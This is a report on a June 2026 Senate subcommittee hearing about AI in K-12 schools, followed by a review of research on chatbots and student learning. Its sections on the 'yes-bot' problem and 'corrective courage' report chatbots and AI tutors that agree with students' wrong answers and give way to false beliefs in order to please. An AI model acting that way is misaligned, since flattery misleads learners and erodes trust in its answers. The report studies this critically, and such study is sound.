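# The June 2026 Senate hearing on AI in schools and the guardrails its witnesses proposed

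## The hearing of June 16, 2026

On the afternoon of June 16, 2026, a United States Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "The Future of K-12 Education in the Age of ..." K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to twelfth grade, roughly ages 5 to 18. The three witnesses were the head of a company that produces artificial intelligence (AI) courses, the head of a nonprofit that works on education technology, and a state secretary of education. They wanted schools to use AI, but with guardrails, training for teachers, and people still making the important judgments.

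Most of the discussion concerned generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content on request. *Written Testimony of Delaware Education Secretary Cynthia “Cindy” Marten* describes students using it to research topics, summarize information, find ideas and get feedback, and teachers using it to draft lesson materials and complete paperwork.

In this debate, a "guardrail" is any limit meant to keep AI use safe or useful. A developer can build one into a tool, such as a tutoring program that gives hints but withholds answers. A legislature, state agency or school district can set one by rule, for instance by forbidding teachers to type students' names into a chatbot. A person can also apply one, as when a teacher reads an AI-drafted lesson before using it. A built-in limit fails if the developer removes it or students find a way around it, a rule needs somebody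 to enforce it, and a human check is worth little if the person doesn't have time to check or doesn't know what to look for. According to Vilcarino's Education Week report, *At U.S. Senate Hearing, a Call for AI That Protects 'Human Judgment'* (2026), no federal policy set guardrails for AI in schools at the time of the hearing. Some states and many districts had set their own.

### Who took part

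The Subcommittee on Education and the American Family is part of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). Its chairman is Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican who spent decades as a teacher and coach. The ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party, is Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat. The Senate HELP Committee's hearing page, *The Future of K-12 Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists three witnesses, two of them from the senators' home states: Joshua Jones, chief executive of QuantHub in Birmingham, Alabama; Erin Mote, chief executive of InnovateEDU and the EDSAFE AI Alliance in Brooklyn; and Cynthia Marten, Delaware's secretary of education. (A summary by jgalvan (2026) for the Association for Career and Technical Education mistakenly calls Jones "Joshua James".)

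Each witness had something at stake. QuantHub builds courses in AI and data literacy for schools, universities and employers, and has worked with Alabama's education department for four years, so federal money for such courses would enlarge its market. Mote's InnovateEDU is a nonprofit, and the EDSAFE AI Alliance, which she leads, runs "policy labs" with states and school districts and is developing a benchmark for how AI tools affect learning. Several of her recommendations would steer schools toward standards her own organizations help write. Marten was a deputy secretary of the U.S. Department of Education in the Biden administration. Her Delaware agency has published a target of having at least 75% of the state's districts and charter schools (publicly funded schools that run themselves) using AI tools by June 2028 while complying fully with state requirements on privacy, security and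 human review.

The witnesses were also familiar with one another's work. Delaware's education department published a guide to AI and media literacy in partnership with an EDSAFE policy lab, as Mote (2026) mentions in her written testimony. This affects how much to read into the agreement among the three, though it doesn't make their testimony wrong. Whiteboard Advisors' *Senate Hearing Marks a Shift in the K-12 AI Debate* reported that lawmakers and witnesses spent little time on whether schools should use AI at all, and took this as a sign of where the debate was heading. But nobody on the panel had come to argue that schools should keep the technology out. The panel also had no AI developer, working classroom teacher or academic researcher.

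### Earlier hearings

The House education subcommittee had already held a hearing on AI in schools on April 1, 2025, and Mote testified there too. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (House Committee on Education and Workforce, 2025) is the transcript. The chairman, Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, showed a short video on the technology's potential. He also listed risks but said none of them amounted to a call for new federal mandates. The senior Democrat, Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon, complained that the administration had eliminated the federal Office of Educational Technology. At the 2026 hearing, Mote asked the Senate to bring that office back.

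The full HELP committee held a hearing on AI on October 9, 2025, that covered patients and workers as well as education. *AI and the Future of Learning* (Bailey, 2025) is the education statement given to that hearing by a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who spoke only for himself. Two House hearings followed in early 2026. *House Holds Hearing on Building an AI-Ready America* (kwest, 2026) lists the witnesses for January 14, who included a digital rights advocate, a legal scholar, and representatives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and MagicSchool AI, which sells AI tools to schools. On February 24, the House education subcommittee heard from Microsoft, West Virginia's school superintendent, the training organization Teach For America and a dean of education. These witnesses said teachers wanted "guidance and guardrails", according to *Teachers Want ‘Guardrails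 and Guidance’ on AI Use, Experts Tell Congress* (Sparks, 2026). The main requests at the June hearing were therefore familiar, but senators from both parties spent much of their time on possible harm to children's thinking.

### What a hearing can do

A subcommittee hearing gathers information. It cannot make law, spend money or give orders to a school or a software company. Subcommittees answer to their parent committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025). Many can consider and recommend bills, but those bills would still go to the full committee, the whole Senate, the House and the president. The official page for June 16 lists no bill. Under the Senate HELP Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, a subcommittee needs authorization from a majority of the full committee to issue a subpoena or take testimony under oath.

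Tuberville announced in his opening statement that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and policy questions for Congress, would soon begin a study of AI in schools. He, Blunt Rochester and Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, had requested the study on June 4.

The witnesses' claims come from their written testimony and their answers to senators' questions. HELP's rules require witnesses to file written testimony at least 48 hours ahead and to limit their spoken remarks to a brief summary of it. Senators then ask questions, and they often send more after the hearing for witnesses to answer in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees seldom limit the length of written statements, so witnesses can set out an argument in full and give sources. Spoken answers are shorter and looser,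 and they are harder to find afterwards. The testimony committees post often omits the questions and answers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*, but a recording of the whole hearing is available.

In reply to one senator, Mote said that learning rises by about 4.5 percentage points when a human works with a student alone, and by 10 when AI gives that person timely information about the student. She named no study, and neither number is in her written testimony. The written testimony is better sourced, with 29 footnotes, but they need checking too. Her figure for how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers comes from researchers at the Wharton School, a business school, but its footnote leads to a Stanford University review of research on schools.

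### An "arrival technology"

Mote called generative AI an "arrival technology", an idea that explains much of why guardrails are hard to put in place. When a school district adopts technology, it usually decides what it needs, reviews products, signs a contract, runs a pilot, and trains its staff. At each stage, someone can ask what happens to student data or whether the product works, and can refuse it. Generative AI mostly bypassed these stages. Students and teachers opened accounts on their own phones and laptops, out of habits they had formed as consumers, and schools had to work out a policy for something already in daily use. On this account, tighter purchasing rules would still give a district no control over the chatbots students use at home.

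Mote said that about 85% of teachers and 86% of students use AI, citing a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Her testimony does not give the survey's dates or the grades it covered. Blunt Rochester gave figures of 84% of high school students and 85% of teachers, according to her office's *Ranking Member Blunt Rochester Questions Experts on AI in K-12 Education*, and attributed them only to "reports". The Center Square's *Educators seek balance between AI innovation, traditional learning* reported her student figure as 84% of all students, not just those in high school.

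Other surveys give lower figures, at least for teachers. Sparks cited a poll by the EdWeek Research Center in which just over 60% of K-12 teachers had used AI-based tools in their classrooms in 2025, nearly double the share two years earlier. Classroom use is narrower than use for work, which may account for part of the gap. The senators' request to GAO, the Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Letter to GAO on AI in K-12* (2026), cites a survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India, taken from a 2026 report by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Only 3% reported not using AI, but only 3% said they regularly integrated it into their practice, and 37% said they were beginning to explore it. The exact percentages are not reliable, because the sample is small, it mixes two countries, and respondents could pick more than one category. Still, the results suggest that a very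 high share of teachers can report using AI even when few use it regularly. The one figure on how often students use AI is older. At the April 2025 hearing, Kiley said that nearly half of K-12 students used ChatGPT at least weekly.

Marten told the subcommittee that Delaware's education department had scanned the AI tools in use across the state, and that adults accounted for about 70% of the uses schools reported, mainly for planning, productivity and operations. The scan counted uses that districts and charter schools knew about, while the national surveys counted people, so the two do not conflict. If anything, the contrast fits Mote's account. Schools bring in AI largely for staff, and much of students' use happens elsewhere.

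### The three cases

Jones, who spoke for workforce preparation, said that schools revise a curriculum every five to ten years, while AI changes far faster. At QuantHub, AI agents draft the lessons, and instructional designers, faculty and subject experts check them before any student sees them. Jones said this has cut the work on a module from about 200 hours to about six hours of expert checking. He called that a twenty-fold improvement, though his figures imply a factor of about 33. The resulting units fit into existing courses in math, science, social studies and career education, so teachers don't have to add a class. He also described a program that has placed 100 high school and undergraduate students in paid data and AI internships, with more than fifty employers taking part. He asked Congress to fund curricula that schools can update every semester, to give teacher training at least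 as much weight as content in workforce education grants, and to support paid work experience from high school on. He told the senators that the Alabama model "works", and the internship placements give that claim some support. But his written testimony includes only counts of enrollments, credentials, training hours and placements, with no measure of what students learned.

Mote's concern was safety, and she wanted the rules to depend on the type of tool. She said general chatbots for the public are built to please users and keep them coming back, so they agree with users and give them answers, while a tool designed for teaching should make the student do the work. She proposed a "waterfall" of federal rules, strictest for open-ended consumer chatbots and for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and progressively lighter for narrow classroom tools such as a text annotator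 for students with dyslexia. If one heavy law covered everything, she argued, poor and rural districts without lawyers and technical staff would lose tools that their students depend on. She also made the most requests of the federal government, including a restored federal office for educational technology, a joint research program across three agencies, and money for teacher training, internet access and network security.

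Marten made the case for the states. Delaware issued guidance on generative AI in 2024, organized around student data, ethical use, equity, and better teaching and learning. It then found that districts had to judge complicated products with little information beyond what vendors told them. She offered the state's AI Assurance Lab as the answer. The lab tests tools and shares its findings with every district, and the districts decide what to buy. She spent a good part of her statement on what Delaware students had told her department. They worried about invented facts and about privacy, and one wanted AI to be a collaborator and "not something to do all the work for us". She concluded that the students were asking adults to lead responsibly, not to slow down. She did not report how many students her department had spoken to or how it had chosen them, so the quotations are useful as illustrations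 but weak evidence of what students in general want. Her written testimony closes with priorities (AI literacy, continuing support for teachers, and sound governance) and names no federal program or sum of money.

Marten, Jones and Mote agreed on the need for training. Marten said a tool is no good if the person using it does not know how, and Jones and Mote both wanted federal money to train teachers. All three also wanted human judgment involved, but they had different people in mind. Jones wanted an expert to check a lesson before it reaches the classroom. Mote had in mind chiefly the teacher or tutor, who uses what the AI reports about a student to decide what to do next. Marten would add a trained reviewer who tests the product before a district relies on it. Each of these people would catch different problems. An expert who approves a lesson in advance cannot see that a particular student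 has stopped thinking, and a teacher with thirty students is badly placed to find out where a vendor sends their data.

### The senators' questions

The sharpest exchange came when Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, questioned AI companies' motives. *AI Use in Classrooms Needs a Lot More Scrutiny*, from his office, has the full transcript. Murphy said children had already handed critical thinking, friendship and even moral advice over to AI, and that the companies behind it profit from more use whether or not anyone learns. He asked what would stop teachers from being drawn in just as their students had been. Mote replied that the risk is different for a brain that is still developing, and that if she made the rules they would be "rental car rules, 25 and over", a reference to the age at which American car rental firms commonly drop their restrictions on young drivers. Taken literally,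 that would bar every K-12 student from AI. But her written testimony rejects categorical bans and praises Vermont schools where students use AI as a research partner, so the remark was probably a quip about brain development.

Murphy thought it "a little naive" to suppose that adults were immune. He pointed out that teachers need a license before they enter a classroom, and asked why experts should not also approve an AI product before it reaches a teacher. Neither witness said yes. Mote described the benchmark that her group is developing with Arizona State University, and praised states that test tools and publish what they find. Marten said that a person can notice the pull of an algorithm and stop, and that schools should stay focused on whether students learned. Both approaches would leave schools better informed and free to choose, but the hearing did not resolve whether AI products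 should need approval before teachers can use them.

Kaine worried less about products than about the relationship between a child and a teacher, which he said AI will not recreate, as reported in News Radio KOTA's *Lawmakers wrestle over whether AI can make the grade in America’s classrooms* (2026). Blunt Rochester spoke as the grandmother of a three-year-old who will finish high school in 2039. She said that the effects of AI on cognitive development are poorly understood and that guidance on safe use varies greatly from place to place. She also objected to that day's announcement that the Department of Education would transfer some of its core functions to other agencies. This limited the afternoon's bipartisanship, since several of Mote's requests would need a federal education department with the staff to carry them out.

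Tuberville hoped that AI could let students learn at their own pace and give teachers more time to teach. His questions in *Tuberville Leads HELP Subcommittee Hearing on AI in K-12 Education*, from the Office of Senator Tommy Tuberville, were about privacy, accuracy, rural schools, and students who come to depend on the technology instead of learning to think. He later asked the witnesses what is known about its long-term effect on cognition. Mote answered that there are no causal studies of the long-term impact on social or cognitive development. A causal study, such as a randomized trial, can show whether using a tool caused a change or merely coincided with it. Her written testimony cites the Stanford review for a broader claim, that there are no high-quality causal studies of student AI use in American K-12 schools. That claim also covers short-term studies, so a sound trial lasting a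 few weeks would disprove it but not her spoken answer.

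## Students' own thinking and what trials show

Tuberville's question about long-term effects on cognition reflected people's main worry that afternoon, that students who take their answers from a chatbot will skip the thinking an assignment calls for. In Mote's account, a student gets stuck and asks a chatbot, which its developer has tuned to please. The chatbot supplies an answer or approves the student's own wrong one, and the student moves on without the effort that would have fixed the idea in memory. The homework still looks fine, perhaps better than usual, so nobody notices a problem until the student takes an exam without the chatbot.

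Researchers have mostly tested parts of this chain separately. Some measured how readily people accept wrong answers, and others let students practice with a chatbot and then tested them without it. Few followed participants for more than a few weeks.

### Productive struggle and the "yes-bot"

Teachers call this effort "productive struggle". Mote uses the term without defining it, but it ordinarily means working at a problem that is hard for the student but within reach. She connects it to the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks a learner can manage with some help but not yet alone. An algebra student who tries one method, sees why it fails and finds another has practiced recalling methods and choosing between them. A student facing a problem far beyond that zone mostly gets frustrated, and a clear explanation would do more good. Teachers help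 students all day, so the complaint about chatbots is specifically about help that comes too early and does too much of the student's work.

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with a student. In *The Yes-Bot Problem*, Mishra (2025), of Arizona State University, uses "yes-bot" for a system so agreeable that it confirms what the user already thinks. The paper starts from an experiment in which researchers asked five language models to check a simulated student's work. When the student mentioned a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, and when the student mentioned the right one, it rose by as much. The student's suggestion shifted results by 30% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and by 8% for the larger GPT-4o.

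The experiment involved no real students and covered only single exchanges. Mishra thinks longer conversations are worse because the student builds on the approved mistake, the chatbot elaborates on it, and both drift further from the truth. Beginners are the least able to notice, since spotting a bad answer takes the knowledge they are trying to acquire. He therefore expects AI to widen the gap between strong and weak students. His argument doesn't rest on measurements, but several trials provide relevant evidence.

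Mote cites Mishra in her case against consumer chatbots, but his remedy is different. He would welcome less agreeable systems, but he says that better prompts, checklists and more sophisticated guardrails miss the point, which is whether students care enough about the work to notice when a chatbot is just agreeing with them. In a position paper summarized in TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci argue that AI tutors, not only consumer chatbots, can reinforce misconceptions by giving way when a student insists on a false belief.

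As evidence for the last step, the fall in performance, Mote cited Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, a research group that she said had documented "a clear performance cliff" once students lose access to AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the review she was citing, reports that students did better at math practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but that effects were mixed when they were tested without it. Only a few of the studies reviewed found a marked drop that would fit Mote's statement that independent performance "plummets."

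### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Mote's most alarming numbers come from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The paper is also the source of the term "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning, with little or no checking. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands one part of a job to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. A teacher would have trouble telling the two apart, since in both cases the student types a question and gets a reply.

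In the first of their three experiments, 359 people at a university behavioral laboratory each answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

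Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone. The other 238 could choose to use a chatbot that appeared beside each question and ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each time with a short explanation.

When participants opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Mote's 80% is therefore correct, but it leaves out the condition that participants had opened the chatbot. They did so on only 52.8% of the questions for which it was set to give a wrong answer, so they adopted a planted error on about 42% of those questions (0.528 × 0.798).

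People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. It was faulty about half the time, so the group with access averaged about 51%, slightly better than the group without. A real chatbot would get far fewer than half of these puzzles wrong. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group with the chatbot rated its confidence at 77.0 on average and the group without at 65.3.

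Mote's "nearly twelve percent" is this gap of 11.7 percentage points, or about 18% in relative terms. Her description of it was not quite right. Each participant gave one confidence rating for the whole set of puzzles, so the figure compares people with and without access to AI, not people before and after they accepted an error. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after every answer, and the increase was smaller, from 77.5 to 82.2. Confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

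Mote attributed the extra confidence to the yes-bot's "accommodating tone", but the experiments didn't test that. The chatbot gave its planted answer regardless of what the participant thought, and Shaw and Nave did not compare an agreeable version with a blunt one. They measured deference to a confident answer, so a chatbot that never flattered anyone could produce the same result.

The participants were not schoolchildren either. The second experiment recruited 138 people from a university laboratory and 347 from Prolific, a website that pays adults to take part in research. All 450 people in the third came from Prolific. Children might defer more than adults, as Mote assumes when she calls them neurologically vulnerable, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

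Shaw and Nave also tested whether time pressure or incentives changed how often people followed the chatbot's bad advice. A 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered overall accuracy but made no clear difference to how often they followed it. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, but still followed more than half of them. It is unclear whether the payment, the feedback or both made the difference, but a teacher who marks work promptly provides similar feedback.

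In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow faulty advice, which fits Mishra's worry about weaker students. Shaw and Nave found no such link in the second experiment. Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor, and people who trusted it more followed it more often.

Shaw and Nave studied what people do while a chatbot is available and did not test anyone later, so the experiments cannot show that relying on AI makes a person worse at reasoning without it.

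### The Turkish high-school trial

A trial in Türkiye comes closer to the cliff Mote described, and it directly tested a built-in guardrail. Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. About 1,000 high school students attended four 90-minute math sessions over a semester. Some practiced with GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like the public ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. A comparison group had only books and notes. All the students then took an exam without any help.

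During practice, the GPT Base students scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the GPT Tutor students scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the students who had practiced without AI, but the GPT Base students scored 17% lower, a result that Walker, Fesler and colleagues also report in the November 2026 update of the Stanford review.

These percentages are relative to the comparison group's score, not points on the test. Suppose the students without AI scored 30 out of 100 on both the practice and the exam. Practice scores would then be about 44 (30 × 1.48) with the plain chatbot and about 68 (30 × 2.27) with the guarded one. On the exam, the plain chatbot's users would score about 25 (30 × 0.83), a loss of five points rather than seventeen. Because the loss is a gap between groups, it means these students learned less from their practice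 than they would have with a textbook, not that they forgot math they already knew.

The guardrails prevented most of the harm, the result supporters of purpose-built tools usually quote, but they did not produce extra learning. Students using GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but showed no gain on the exam, so a school that judged the tool by practice scores would have badly overrated it.

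Both versions used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Later models make fewer mistakes in school math, which should help students who want an explanation. They can also finish more of the homework without the student's help, which makes it more tempting to let them do it. The result of a repeat trial today is hard to predict.

### What newer trials add

Several newer studies support the idea that students lose out when AI does the work. In a Brazilian trial, Barcaui had 85 business undergraduates prepare a presentation with ChatGPT or with traditional resources, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored lower, but they had spent only 3.2 hours preparing, against 5.8 hours for the others. That difference in time may fully explain the lower scores. This is still the harm the witnesses had in mind, but ChatGPT users who spent the full 5.8 hours might have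 lost little.

Students are also poor judges of what helps them. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England study two passages by taking notes, asking a chatbot, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. Yet the students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. The model was GPT-3.5, the oldest in this group of trials, but there is no obvious reason a better model would make note-taking useless.

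By contrast, two American trials found that students learned more with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay on it. Those with AI knew more both at the end and a week later. The benefit lasted better among students who had mostly asked for explanations than among those who had mostly had the AI draft the essay. But the students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Anand and Idan had 179 undergraduates, most of them in engineering, study machine learning for three days, and ChatGPT raised their scores. Students who were better at prompting the system and checking its output gained more, as Mishra would expect. Contrary to what he would expect, their grades and prior knowledge of the subject made no difference.

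The evidence on withholding answers is now more mixed too. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, a 2025 model. One group immediately got the correct answer and an explanation, while the other first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The second group reported more independence and mental effort but scored lower on the test afterwards, so extra effort evidently does not always improve learning. In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues tested a GPT-4o chatbot with 241 students in grades 7 to 9, adding prompts about either study strategies or the usefulness of the material. Neither addition improved learning compared with the standard chatbot.

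Walker and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with the Turkish trial. GPT Tutor had guidance from the teachers and never simply gave students the answer. Cao's hints came from the AI and eventually led to the answer, and Fütterer's prompts added study advice without changing the content. On that reading, the teachers' knowledge of the problems made the difference in Türkiye, and a vendor can't supply that knowledge by telling a chatbot to be Socratic. This guess is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly yet, and the studies also differ in students' age, subject and country.

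Requiring students to try a task before getting AI help is another popular rule with weak results in trials. Singh and colleagues had 97 graduate students write debugging hints, some with AI help on demand and others with AI help only after submitting their own attempt. Scores on a later test did not clearly differ. In Spain, Rotter and colleagues used software to decide when 105 university students could use a chatbot during reading tasks. Those students scored higher than classmates with unlimited access, but not clearly higher than students with no chatbot.

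### Causal studies of American students

Almost none of these participants attended an American school. Mote correctly reported the March review when she wrote that causal studies in US K-12 schools are lacking. Fesler and colleagues searched a collection of more than 800 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence, none of which covered K-12 students in the United States. Much of the research involved adults, took place abroad, or lasted no longer than a single sitting.

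The search behind that review ended in October 2025, eight months before the hearing. Stanford's AI Hub for Education published the update on November 10, 2026, covering papers that appeared through the end of June. The number of strong causal studies had risen from 20 to 52, and five of the new ones dealt with students in American K-12 schools. At least three of those five were available before Mote testified, two from 2025 and one from May 2026. The claim was therefore out of date by the hearing, though senators and their staff could not have learned that from the review she cited. Chris Agnew, who co-wrote the review, used safer wording in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A*, saying there had been no such research "until recently".

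The five studies don't point in one direction:

- Oreopoulos, Liut, Sungu and Low ran the largest randomized trial, with 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools. Students practiced math on a computer platform with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed them down, so they finished fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. It helped on one practiced item, and only when students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on.
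- Heldreth and colleagues randomly assigned 58 high school students to learn some neuroscience from a static digital textbook or from an AI-based version with quizzes and feedback. The AI group did better immediately and again three to seven days later. Because the AI version added several things at once, the trial can't show which of them helped.
- Schechter and colleagues produced two studies of Coursemojo, an AI program for reading and writing lessons. Sixth-graders who used it scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state English test in one study, and 10.5 points higher on the Texas reading test in the other, where a second test showed no clear difference. The researchers did not assign students at random, so the schools or teachers using Coursemojo may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected scores.
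- Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 3.2 million student interactions with ALEKS, a math practice program used from grade 5 through college.

The ALEKS study comes nearest to testing the witnesses' whole chain of reasoning among ordinary students. Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students began spending less time on the word problems when nobody was supervising them. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. For a student with a 75% chance of being right, a fall of that size would lower the chance to about 69%, because odds of 3 to 1 would become 2.25 to 1.

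The researchers could not see which students had used a chatbot, so they inferred use from the pattern. Something else may have made word problems harder for students in those years. But the drop appeared for the type of problem a chatbot could most easily solve, and it followed a drop in study time, as one would expect if the witnesses are right. The finding also concerns chatbot use without a school's involvement, which trials of approved classroom tools cannot measure.

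Most of the studies added in the update took place at colleges, and many measured learning in science or computing. The review team drew mainly on papers posted online before journal publication and used an AI model for the first screening, so the review may have missed some good studies. The total of 52 includes a few studies of older AI that did not generate text. Google's charitable arm helped pay for the review, which covers trials of Google products. These limits don't make the conclusions look unreasonable, and the review team says its findings don't generalize to American schools at large.

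Their main conclusion is that AI looks more useful when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, and that neither use consistently improves learning. Meltzer (2026) opened her Chalkbeat report on the update, *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, with a blunter version: "Most AI tools don't help students learn." This is a little too strong, since many of the studies did find gains, including some with ordinary chatbots. But nobody can yet predict from a tool's description whether it will improve learning.

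The evidence supports Mote's spoken answer to Tuberville, which concerned only long-term effects, better than it supports her written claim. Several of the follow-up tests came within about a week, and Barcaui's 45-day interval was unusually long. The new research on social and emotional effects includes a six-week trial of a well-being app and a two-week trial of AI companions, both with university students. The evidence doesn't show whether the losses in learning last, and Walker and colleagues say it still doesn't show whether AI produces lasting gains.

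### Three AI tutors, three results

The results of AI tutor trials reported in 2026 varied widely. Researchers usually express such results in standard deviations, which measure how spread out scores are, because a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

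That is roughly what happened in Sierra Leone, where Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI ran an eight-week trial with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. Teachers built Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, into half of their math lessons. Students worked in pairs toward goals the teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose 0.258 standard deviations more than those of students who had normal lessons. Google DeepMind's June 2026 summary, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...*, equates this to more than a year of typical progress. That implies a typical year there adds less than 0.26 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects slow ordinary progress as well as a good tutor. Students who were already strong in math gained the most, which matches part of Mishra's prediction.

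In a separate trial from the one with 6,997 students, Oreopoulos and Low tested the AI tutor on Khan Academy, a free website for lessons and practice, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They report in *One Click Away* (2026) that students made similarly small gains whether they had Khan Academy with the tutor or without it. Students who had the tutor seldom used it.

The third result was negative. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to drop an average student to about the 36th percentile.

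Differences in use probably explain some of this. In Sierra Leone the teacher decided when the class used AI and what for, and the lesson didn't go ahead without it. In Tennessee students decided for themselves whether to use the tutor. If one student in ten uses a tutor and gains 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain across the school is only 0.03, which would be hard to detect in a trial. The Tennessee result shows what a school is likely to get if it buys a tutor and leaves the rest to the students. It doesn't rule out a benefit to students who work with the tutor, but the schoolwide result may be more useful to a superintendent.

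The trials also differed in their comparison groups, which may matter just as much. The Sierra Leone trial compared AI lessons with ordinary lessons, so its result includes any effects of pair work, class discussions and a new way of planning lessons. A trial that gave the other classes the same routines without AI might have found a smaller effect. The Tennessee comparison isolates the tutor's effect much better, because both groups had Khan Academy.

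The university trial is harder to explain. College students have more freedom over when and how they study, and some may have used the tutor to get through assignments, as the GPT Base students did in Türkiye. Final grades also depend on each instructor's assessments and marking, so they are not the same kind of measure as a common math test. Another university trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains from AI components that instructors designed for their own classes. It offers little evidence on whether the benefits build up with practice, since only three classes in the analysis contributed data from a second or third term with AI.

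Age may also matter. In the Duval County, Florida, tutoring study that Mote cited, second-graders improved and older children did not. Supervision may be another factor, since a British trial in which human tutors checked the AI's messages also had good results. No trial has varied all of these factors in turn, so a school official can't learn from the trials whether "AI tutoring" works in general.

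### Thirty-nine positive meta-analyses

Published summaries of the research give a far more optimistic picture than the individual trials. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, and policymakers often treat it as the best evidence available. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported that all 39 published meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. That unanimity is suspicious because the careful trials had mixed results.

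Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Bloomington, Indiana, audited 14 of the 39. He found impossible statistics, references to papers that don't exist, and conclusions that went well beyond the data. Some of the underlying studies cited research on generative AI supposedly published before the public could use it. Many didn't measure learning from AI at all. One compared nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI against others who had no study sessions, so it mostly measured the value of studying. Another counted feeling less anxious after talking to a chatbot as a benefit for students.

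The 14 papers appeared in journals from major publishers, and other researchers have cited them more than 3,000 times. A Nature journal retracted one meta-analysis almost a year after publishing it, following a complaint from two Norwegian scholars. O'Neill's audit did not cover the other 25. But Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT who hosted a webinar on the findings, said all of the meta-analyses were flawed.

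Even a correctly calculated average of published studies will be too high if researchers tend to publish successes and shelve failures, a problem called publication bias. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited work on its benefits. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), which used a larger set of data, supports him. It re-analyzed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, along with extreme differences between studies.

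Because of those differences, Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objected to asking whether AI works in education. She compared it to asking whether math education works, because the answer depends on what people are actually doing. Giving a student access to a general chatbot, for example, is different from adding AI to a practice program. The Stanford reviewers avoided some of this problem by describing the studies separately instead of calculating an overall average. O'Neill has begun a meta-analysis of 44 well-designed experiments, and Barshay describes the picture so far as "far less sanguine".

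Looking only at math helps somewhat. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in math education, which its authors update as new studies appear. The first version combined 15 studies and found a small positive effect of 0.31 standard deviations, close to the Sierra Leone result. *LLAMA LIMA* describes the research as highly varied in its teaching methods and in how AI is used, so the figure averages over lessons that may have little in common beyond the subject.

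## Keeping teachers' judgment in decisions about students

The witnesses also used "human judgment" to mean that adults, not software, should decide matters that affect a student. "No tool or curriculum teaches a child," Marten told the senators, according to Whiteboard Advisors. "The teacher teaches the child."

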